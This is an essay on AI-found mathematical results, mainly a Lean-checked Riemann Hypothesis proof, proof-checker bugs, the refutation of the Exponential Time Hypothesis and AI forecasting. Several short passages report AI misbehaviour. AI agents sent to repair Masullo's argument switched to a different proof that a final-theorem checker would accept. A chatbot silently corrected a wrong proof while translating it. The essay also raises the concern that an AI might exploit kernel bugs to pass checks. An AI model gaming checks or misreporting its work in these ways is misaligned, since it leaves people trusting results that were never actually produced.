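On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released a four-page note and the Lean source code, but no paper explaining the argument (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code ran to 17 million lines. The Chinese news outlet 大皖新闻 reported that the discovery took less than six weeks (*AI六周，人类十二年*, 2026). *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated work with Claude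 under Alpöge's guidance (cited in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib applied them to Alpöge's code and published the answers the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

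**Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It requires every complex number s where the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof file.

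A changed definition somewhere in a huge library could in principle make "Riemann hypothesis" mean something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof file. The file contained no code that could run, so it could not interfere with the checkers.

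Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded many of these tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code consisted of 175,187 modules, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, his log included these results:

| Checker | Description | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel | accepted every module | finished at about 18:17 UTC |
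| nanoda | independent kernel in Rust | accepted the exported proof | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | kernel with a formal proof of its own soundness | accepted the exported proof | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | kernel modelled closely on the official one | accepted every module | finished at about 21:55 UTC |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition the proof uses. The official kernel, which can use only one thread, was still checking the exported file, but the next day's joint statement lists it among the checkers that accepted the proof.

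A thread is one of the streams of computation that a machine runs in parallel. If all 80 threads were busy throughout, nanoda used about 37 hours of processor time and con-leche used less than four, so these figures are upper limits. Nobody has published how much computing Claude used to find the proof, so the ratio of finding to checking is unknown, but an expert and an AI system spent weeks on a proof that a large computer can check in minutes.

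Human readers would take much longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages, which would take five years of full-time work to read at ten minutes a page. Alpöge's note gave a figure of more than 250,000 pages, but he later said that this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the proof longer. People have barely begun to understand the argument, but they can already be confident that the theorem is true.

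A fast checker also makes it less important to keep proofs short. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how much authors shorten formal proofs by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction in length, compared with 31% for the AI-written proofs in the study, which came from 96 OpenAI projects. Checking can still require a powerful computer, though. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

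### The proof written by hand

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the proof for 12 years without AI, and it covers a wider range of functions than Alpöge's. Masullo had planned to spend another year improving it. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months.

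About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The mathematical physicist John Baez pointed out that chapter 13, which is supposed to derive the conclusion, is still a placeholder. Masullo says the manuscript is nowhere near ready to submit and has errors in its last chapters, according to *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026). As of 25 November, it was an unfinished draft with known errors. Baez thinks its approach is worth understanding even if it fails.

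The two cases show how much the difficulty of checking an answer depends on its form. After months of reading, experts had not settled whether 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose were right, while 17 million lines of Lean could be checked in a day. Finding particular mistakes in the prose was quick, just as a security hole is easy to confirm once someone has found it.

Baez also noticed that some AI agents sent to repair the gaps in Masullo's argument switched partway through to Alpöge and Claude's proof. A checker that looked only at the final theorem would have accepted the result, even though the agents had not repaired Masullo's argument.

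### A valid proof of something else

Even a short formal statement can differ from the one people meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

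An expert can spot that mistake in two lines, but some statements are far longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He says the best evidence that they are right is that the system managed to prove the theorem. This is reasonable evidence because a random slip would often make such a statement false, but a slip could also make it easier to prove.

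Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

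The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is more about proofs than statements. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up, meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. It released a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean result needs m + 5. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

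When a chatbot translates a proof into Lean, it may fix an error instead of exposing it. In one example, a chatbot was given a wrong proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to translate it into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean confirmed the theorem, but someone who saw only that the code compiled might have thought the original proof was right.

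Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The theorem doesn't depend on the stronger bound in that lemma, because the Lean proof doesn't use it. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas, because the Lean check doesn't cover the parts that differ. Alpöge's proof avoids the problem because he released no written version.

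### Bugs in the checkers

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the file didn't show that the conjecture is false.

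The independent checker nanoda had also accepted the file. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that this was a week-old version of nanoda with a different bug, and that the proof happened to get past both checkers. The developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, and they had a fix for Lean's an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system specialized in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers do help, but they can miss errors too.

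In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug outside the kernel, in the software that runs Lean programs, which let a very short false proof pass. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But nanoda runs without Lean, and he built con-leche with a later, fixed version, so the case for the Riemann proof doesn't depend on the faulty software.

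Con-leche was a response to the summer's bugs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote it and proved it sound under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all of them can be interpreted consistently as facts about sets. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", but not errors in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler error would now have to affect both languages in the same way to let a false proof through.

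Some trust is still necessary. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. By another of Gödel's theorems, set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so every checker of this kind needs some assumption. In practice the bigger worry has been that an AI system under pressure to produce a proof would look for a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI system do this without being asked.

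## How mathematical results build on one another

Nobody needs to prove a theorem again once it has passed these checks. Results accumulate when anyone can reuse them with no loss of certainty and without repeating the work behind them. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number is about 2,300 years old, and mathematicians still rely on it.

Mathematical results accumulate, which makes a rare success more valuable because everyone who comes later can use a theorem that one person proved. But accumulation also helps weaker mathematicians, who can use theorems they could never have proved. So it greatly increases the long-run value of a gifted person's work without necessarily increasing her advantage over her colleagues on the next problem.

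### Reuse in Mathlib

Mathlib makes this reuse literal. The library contains Euclid's theorem in the form "for every n, there is a prime at least as large as n", under the name `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`. Here is a complete proof that some prime is at least a million:

`example : ∃ p, 1000000 ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := Nat.exists_infinite_primes 1000000`

The part after `:=` names the old theorem and supplies the number. Lean checks that the theorem fits the new use but doesn't recheck Euclid's argument, and the user doesn't need to know that argument.

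*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes mathematics as a network of statements joined by deductions. Mathlib is such a network, and newcomers can attach very large structures to it. One example is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities say depends directly only on Mathlib.

Lean also tracks gaps in proofs. A user who hasn't yet proved a lemma can write `sorry` in place of the proof and continue. The command `#print axioms` will then reveal the gap in any theorem that uses the lemma, even through a hundred steps. Readers of an ordinary paper have to trace such dependencies themselves.

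### Findings that fail when others repeat them

Researchers in many other fields can't reuse results so safely. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies that had appeared in three leading journals in 2008. The researchers used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and recruited enough participants to have about a 92% chance, on average, of detecting an effect of the reported size. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

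In 2026, a larger project called SCORE reported the results of retesting findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The findings replicated for about half the papers.

A finding that fails to replicate is risky to build on, even though the failure doesn't prove it wrong, because the participants or the setting may have differed. If a theory needs five independent findings, each with an even chance of holding up, the chance that all five do is 1 in 32.

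The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that mathematics has no comparable replication crisis. He added that many papers have long, specialized proofs that few qualified referees are willing to check carefully. An unchecked theorem may therefore be as risky to build on as an unrepeated experiment, though a reader who doubts it can look for the mistake without collecting new data.

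### Theorems that waited for the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians also build on statements that nobody has proved. A conditional theorem has the form "if A, then B", and its proof is valid whether or not A is true. If someone later proves A, B follows immediately, but if someone refutes A, the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe B.

Lowell Schoenfeld proved a theorem of this kind in 1976. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x and li(x) for the expected number. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

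|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / (8π),

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159…. For x = 10²⁰, the expected number is off by at most about 18 billion, out of roughly 2.2 billion billion primes. Alpöge's proof made this bound unconditional, 50 years after Schoenfeld published it, and nobody had to change a line of Schoenfeld's argument.

*A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) builds on earlier work on Dirichlet series, a large family of functions that includes the zeta function. The density hypothesis limits how many zeros such a function can have to the right of a vertical line. Earlier work proved it without unproven assumptions for a large class of these series, but only for lines beyond 9/10. The paper extends this to lines beyond 3/4 by assuming the Lindelöf hypothesis for the zeta function, which follows from the Riemann hypothesis.

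Other theorems still depend on unproved hypotheses. *Statistics of Fundamental Fourier Coefficients of Cusp Forms* (2026) has one that assumes a version of the Riemann hypothesis for automorphic L-functions, a much wider class that includes the zeta function. Alpöge's note also announces a proof for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of zeta, but that proof doesn't cover all automorphic L-functions.

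### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists had built a similar body of results on a hypothesis that turned out to be false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle about making every bracket true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, and the best algorithms known until October 2026 needed about 1.307ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This would mean that the base could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

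The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, where each bracket has up to k items. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, the best method becomes hardly better than trying everything as the brackets get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

Neither hypothesis had a proof. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch says one reason to believe similar conjectures is that many people have tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though he adds that this isn't mathematical evidence. As late as January 2026, the survey *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* described SETH as well accepted.

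On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that refuted both. For any fixed k, it decides whether a k-SAT puzzle has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The O hides a constant. The amount multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c.

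The multiplier shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 1 when n = 2¹⁶, 1/2 when n = 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (brackets), which is too many for any computer to store. A later analysis, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), estimates that algorithms of this general design gain nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the standard method for solving SAT problems in practice.

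OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A day later Anthropic published its own refutation, also formalized in Lean. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gives up some of the algorithm's speed.

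### What the refutation changed

Hundreds of papers had used ETH or SETH to show that other problems were hard, and some of their conclusions are now known to be false. For example, ETH implied that finding the largest clique (a group in which every point is linked to every other) in a network of n points takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. If you swap the linked and unlinked pairs, this becomes the problem of finding the largest group with no links, which *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists among those that now have faster algorithms.

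Other conclusions have lost their support but may still be true. The edit distance between two strings is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH holds, no algorithm can find the edit distance between two strings of length n in n^(2−ε) steps. The refutation of SETH removes that reason for thinking no such algorithm exists, but it doesn't provide one.

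Many of the old bounds still hold if computer scientists make a weaker assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which excludes only running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for puzzles of length L, where ε is any positive number. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict it. For example, ETH ruled out algorithms that find a round trip through every point of a network of n points, drawn without crossings, in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε), which is almost as strong. But nobody has proved that hypothesis either, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if it fails.

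In the Cluster Editing problem, the solver may add or remove at most k links in a network to split it into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Cao and Chen conjectured that the time needed grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Other researchers soon showed that this is false if ETH holds. The disproof of ETH reopened the question, and within weeks *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proved the conjecture using the new algorithm for 3-SAT.

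P versus NP is still open. The new algorithm takes far longer than any fixed power of n, and it doesn't improve on existing algorithms for many NP problems. One is the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same thing happens when a problem asks for a connected set of points. The natural translation needs about n log n variables, which turns the new bound into roughly 2^(n √log n log log n), slower than trying all 2ⁿ sets of points.

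### AI results that rest on other AI results

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems, some of which depended on each other. One proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. No one had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four other papers in the release cite this theorem. The theorem came with a Lean proof, and human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

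The Riemann hypothesis made the theorem obsolete for the zeta function on 20 November, since it excludes all those zeros and more. With the strip alone, the count of primes up to x could differ from the expected count by roughly x^(7/8), or about 3 × 10¹⁷ when x = 10²⁰. That difference is now known to be at most 18 billion. The four papers are unaffected, because the theorem they cite is still true.

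Another paper in the release relies on less certain results. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The same question remained open for solutions in fractions, or rational numbers. OpenAI's 62-page paper answers that no algorithm exists in this case either, but the proof depends on two other new results from the release. As of 10 October nobody had confirmed either of them, so the theorem was still conditional, even for readers who accepted the whole paper.

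Either of the two supporting results could turn out to be wrong, since OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others. If that happened, Hilbert's question would be open again until someone found another way to answer it.

Results can also build on each other quickly. Fifteen days after OpenAI's refutation of ETH, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the savings in computing time to simulating a standard idealized computer that can guess, and that succeeds if any of its guesses works. The paper also proved that further improvements to 3-SAT algorithms would carry over to these simulations without a new argument.

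### More to learn and harder ideas to find

In 2009 Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. People can respond by training for longer, specializing more narrowly or working in teams. In data on US inventors, he found that each decade their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and team size grew by about 17%.

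Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked in 2020 whether ideas are getting harder to find. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of their study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 18. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

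These numbers depend on the units, as chess ratings do. Bloom and his colleagues measured output by percentage growth, so a field that added the same amount every year would show falling productivity even if each addition took no more work than the last. Mathematics has no agreed measure of output, so their test is hard to apply there.

Mathematicians partly escape the burden of knowledge because they can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his own field. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof, so the next generation had less to learn. But new proofs often need methods from old ones, and a mathematician who knows only the theorems' statements can't use those methods. The growing number of authors per paper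 suggests that mathematicians still bear some of the burden.

Progress on some famous problems was so slow that ideas seemed to be running out. The best known method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n^ω steps. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered ω to about 2.3755 in 1990. By August 2026 the record was 2.37117, an improvement of 0.0043 in 36 years. In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 28 times as large. The best algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, and from 2005 each improvement to the base of that exponential was in the fourth decimal place or beyond, until AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

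In both cases progress was slow because of the methods people were using, and much better ideas existed. But these are two of AI's most impressive successes. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given for the October release. Some searches also come to an end. Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is optimal for methods built from arithmetic operations, so no mathematician or machine, however clever, can use them to lower it further.

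The burden of knowledge probably constrains AI systems much less than people. A model learns from the literature of many fields during training, and every copy starts with that knowledge, whereas each human student has to start from scratch. The paper on the zero-free strip describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, the kind of link that narrow specialists can easily miss.

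If the remaining ideas are harder to find, that affects AI systems too, but they can compensate by making more attempts. The chip industry similarly kept up its growth by hiring more researchers.

People still have to study the results to understand them, and AI is producing new ones faster than anyone can read them. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT worked unpaid to prepare a clearer version before the announcement. The team planned to write a proof that people could follow in full, hold an online review before the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

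## What changes when results are noisy or opponents respond

The absence of noise and opponents is among the proposed reasons why mathematics rewards skill so steeply. Bad luck can't make a valid proof wrong, and a theorem doesn't get harder to prove because someone has started working on it. People who run companies, election campaigns or armies have to deal with both luck and opponents. Poker players do too, but over enough hands the best of them still beat the other players, and machines have since beaten the best.

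### How long it takes to recognize a good decision-maker

The simplest model of noisy work is

outcome = skill + luck

where luck averages zero and has nothing to do with skill. Luck of this kind doesn't flatten the returns to skill, because a better decision-maker still does better on average by just as much. It hides the difference from anyone who sees only a few outcomes.

Suppose Clara makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 55% of the time, while a coin-tosser is right 50% of the time. An observer wants a test that wrongly singles out a coin-tosser only 5% of the time and recognizes Clara's advantage 80% of the time. The number of independent decisions the observer needs to see is about

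n = ((1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 0.05 is Clara's advantage. The 0.500 and 0.497 measure how much a single outcome varies for the coin-tosser and for Clara, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and set the two error rates. At one decision a week, Clara would need 15 years to build such a record. If her advantage were half as large, she would need four times as many decisions. Comparing her with a real colleague who is right half the time takes about 1,570 decisions from each of them, because luck affects both records.

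One valid proof settles a mathematical question, and people can use the theorem without knowing how good the mathematician who proved it is. They can't infer that from one proof, since a weaker mathematician may have stumbled on the key idea. In noisy work, by contrast, people often can't tell whether a decision was good, so they have to judge the person who made it.

Short records are misleading. If Clara and the coin-tosser make 50 decisions each, the coin-tosser gets more right than she does about 27% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar estimate for forecasting tournaments, in which a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error beats a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

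But with enough decisions, a small advantage becomes reliable. Out of 780 decisions, Clara should get about 429 right and the coin-tosser 390, and luck typically changes either total by only about 14. Casinos profit from small advantages in this way, but a president who decides only once whether to go to war can't average out the luck.

### Kind and wicked environments

Noise also makes it harder to become skilled. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives weather forecasting as his example of a kind environment. Meteorologists know a lot about how weather develops, have plenty of current data, and soon find out whether their forecasts were right.

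Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and his predictions kept coming true. The feedback he got was quick and plentiful, but it misled him.

Hogarth and his colleagues later described the idea in terms of two settings, as Brooker (2019) recounts in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. People learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, and the environment is kind when the two match. The settings can also differ for an AI system that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world.

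Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often excellent. In 2009 they tried to work out when each of them was right. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people should trust an expert's intuition only if

1. the environment is regular enough to be predictable, and
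2. the expert has had a proper opportunity to learn its regularities.

The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Confidence is not one of the conditions, because people can be as confident about patterns that don't exist as about real ones.

Kahneman and Klein say that an environment has high validity when the cues an expert can see are stably linked to what happens next, even if the outcome isn't certain. Collins, in *Expertise*, lists poker alongside chess as a high-validity environment. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better choice reliably improves her chances. He classes the stock market as low-validity, because share prices should already reflect whatever the public knows.

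### What more data can't remove

More data can remove some kinds of uncertainty. As an observer sees more of Clara's decisions, the typical error in estimating her success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions. But even someone who knew her success rate exactly couldn't say whether her next decision would be right.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, separates the two. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, her average score is

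(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill can reduce only the part of a Brier score that comes from misjudging the true chance. If that chance is 70%, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on average, someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21 because the outcome is random.

How much uncertainty is irreducible, and so how much skill can help, depends on the available information and how far ahead the forecast is. Satellites and computers often let a skilled forecaster put the chance of rain tomorrow close to 0 or 1, which is much better than quoting the seasonal average. For a given day next year, the seasonal average is about the best anyone can offer. Better measurements extend the range of useful forecasts only slowly, because the weather is chaotic.

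Meteorologists have made enough forecasts to know roughly how accurate their forecasts can get. Nobody knows the true chance that a particular government will fall, so the only way to learn whether human political forecasters are near the limit of accuracy is to see if anyone can beat them.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

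The most direct test comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI programs, or bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecasts.

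The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. For yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest season and the earlier ones:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
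|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer difference is so small that luck alone would produce one at least that large 93.5% of the time, though this doesn't prove a tie. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been somewhat better. The best individuals were still human. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in summer, down from nine of the ten in spring.

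ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up around November 2026. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Epoch AI explains that on the benchmark's index, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. In July the superforecasters scored 69.3 and one of the leading AI systems scored 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, the system's developer.

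This is weaker evidence than the Metaculus results. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

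Another problem is that AI systems can copy market prices. About half of the benchmark's score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many systems are given the current market price, which already pools the judgement of many people. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The superforecasters' score on these questions is also unreliable. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, it is based on only 57 questions, which count for as much in their overall score as 521 questions of the other type.

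Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close. He used to believe that forecasting depended on a feel for how things usually go, which the models lacked. He now thinks people often rely on that feel because they lack time for a full analysis. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One of Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

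Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, since AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't clearly passed them. Their explanation, that people are already close to the limit, is much less certain. If they are right, the bots' score should level off near zero, but it would also pass near zero on its way up if much better forecasting were possible. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls the prediction a great test case and expects a clear answer within two years. Even then, the difference may be hard to see, because the irreducible part of the score is the same for everyone and even a large improvement in skill may barely change the total.

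### When everyone improves

A small advantage in forecasting can still earn a trader a lot of money. A startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest. The AI could therefore earn less even if its forecasts kept improving.

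Chess ratings show how this works. On the Elo scale, the expected score of a player with rating A against one with rating B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Expected scores depend only on the rating difference, B − A. If both players study for a year and gain 300 points each, they play much better chess but their expected scores don't change. Either would have gained a great deal by improving alone. Competition can therefore bring the returns to skill close to zero for everyone together, even though each person still benefits from improving.

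Competition can also make luck more important as everyone gets better. If luck is independent of skill, its share of the variation in results is Var(luck) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck)). When skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 3, luck accounts for half of the variation. If weaker competitors then drop out or catch up, so that the standard deviation of skill falls to 1, luck accounts for 90%, even though the average player is better. A similar effect may explain why evidence of skill in picking shares is so hard to find.

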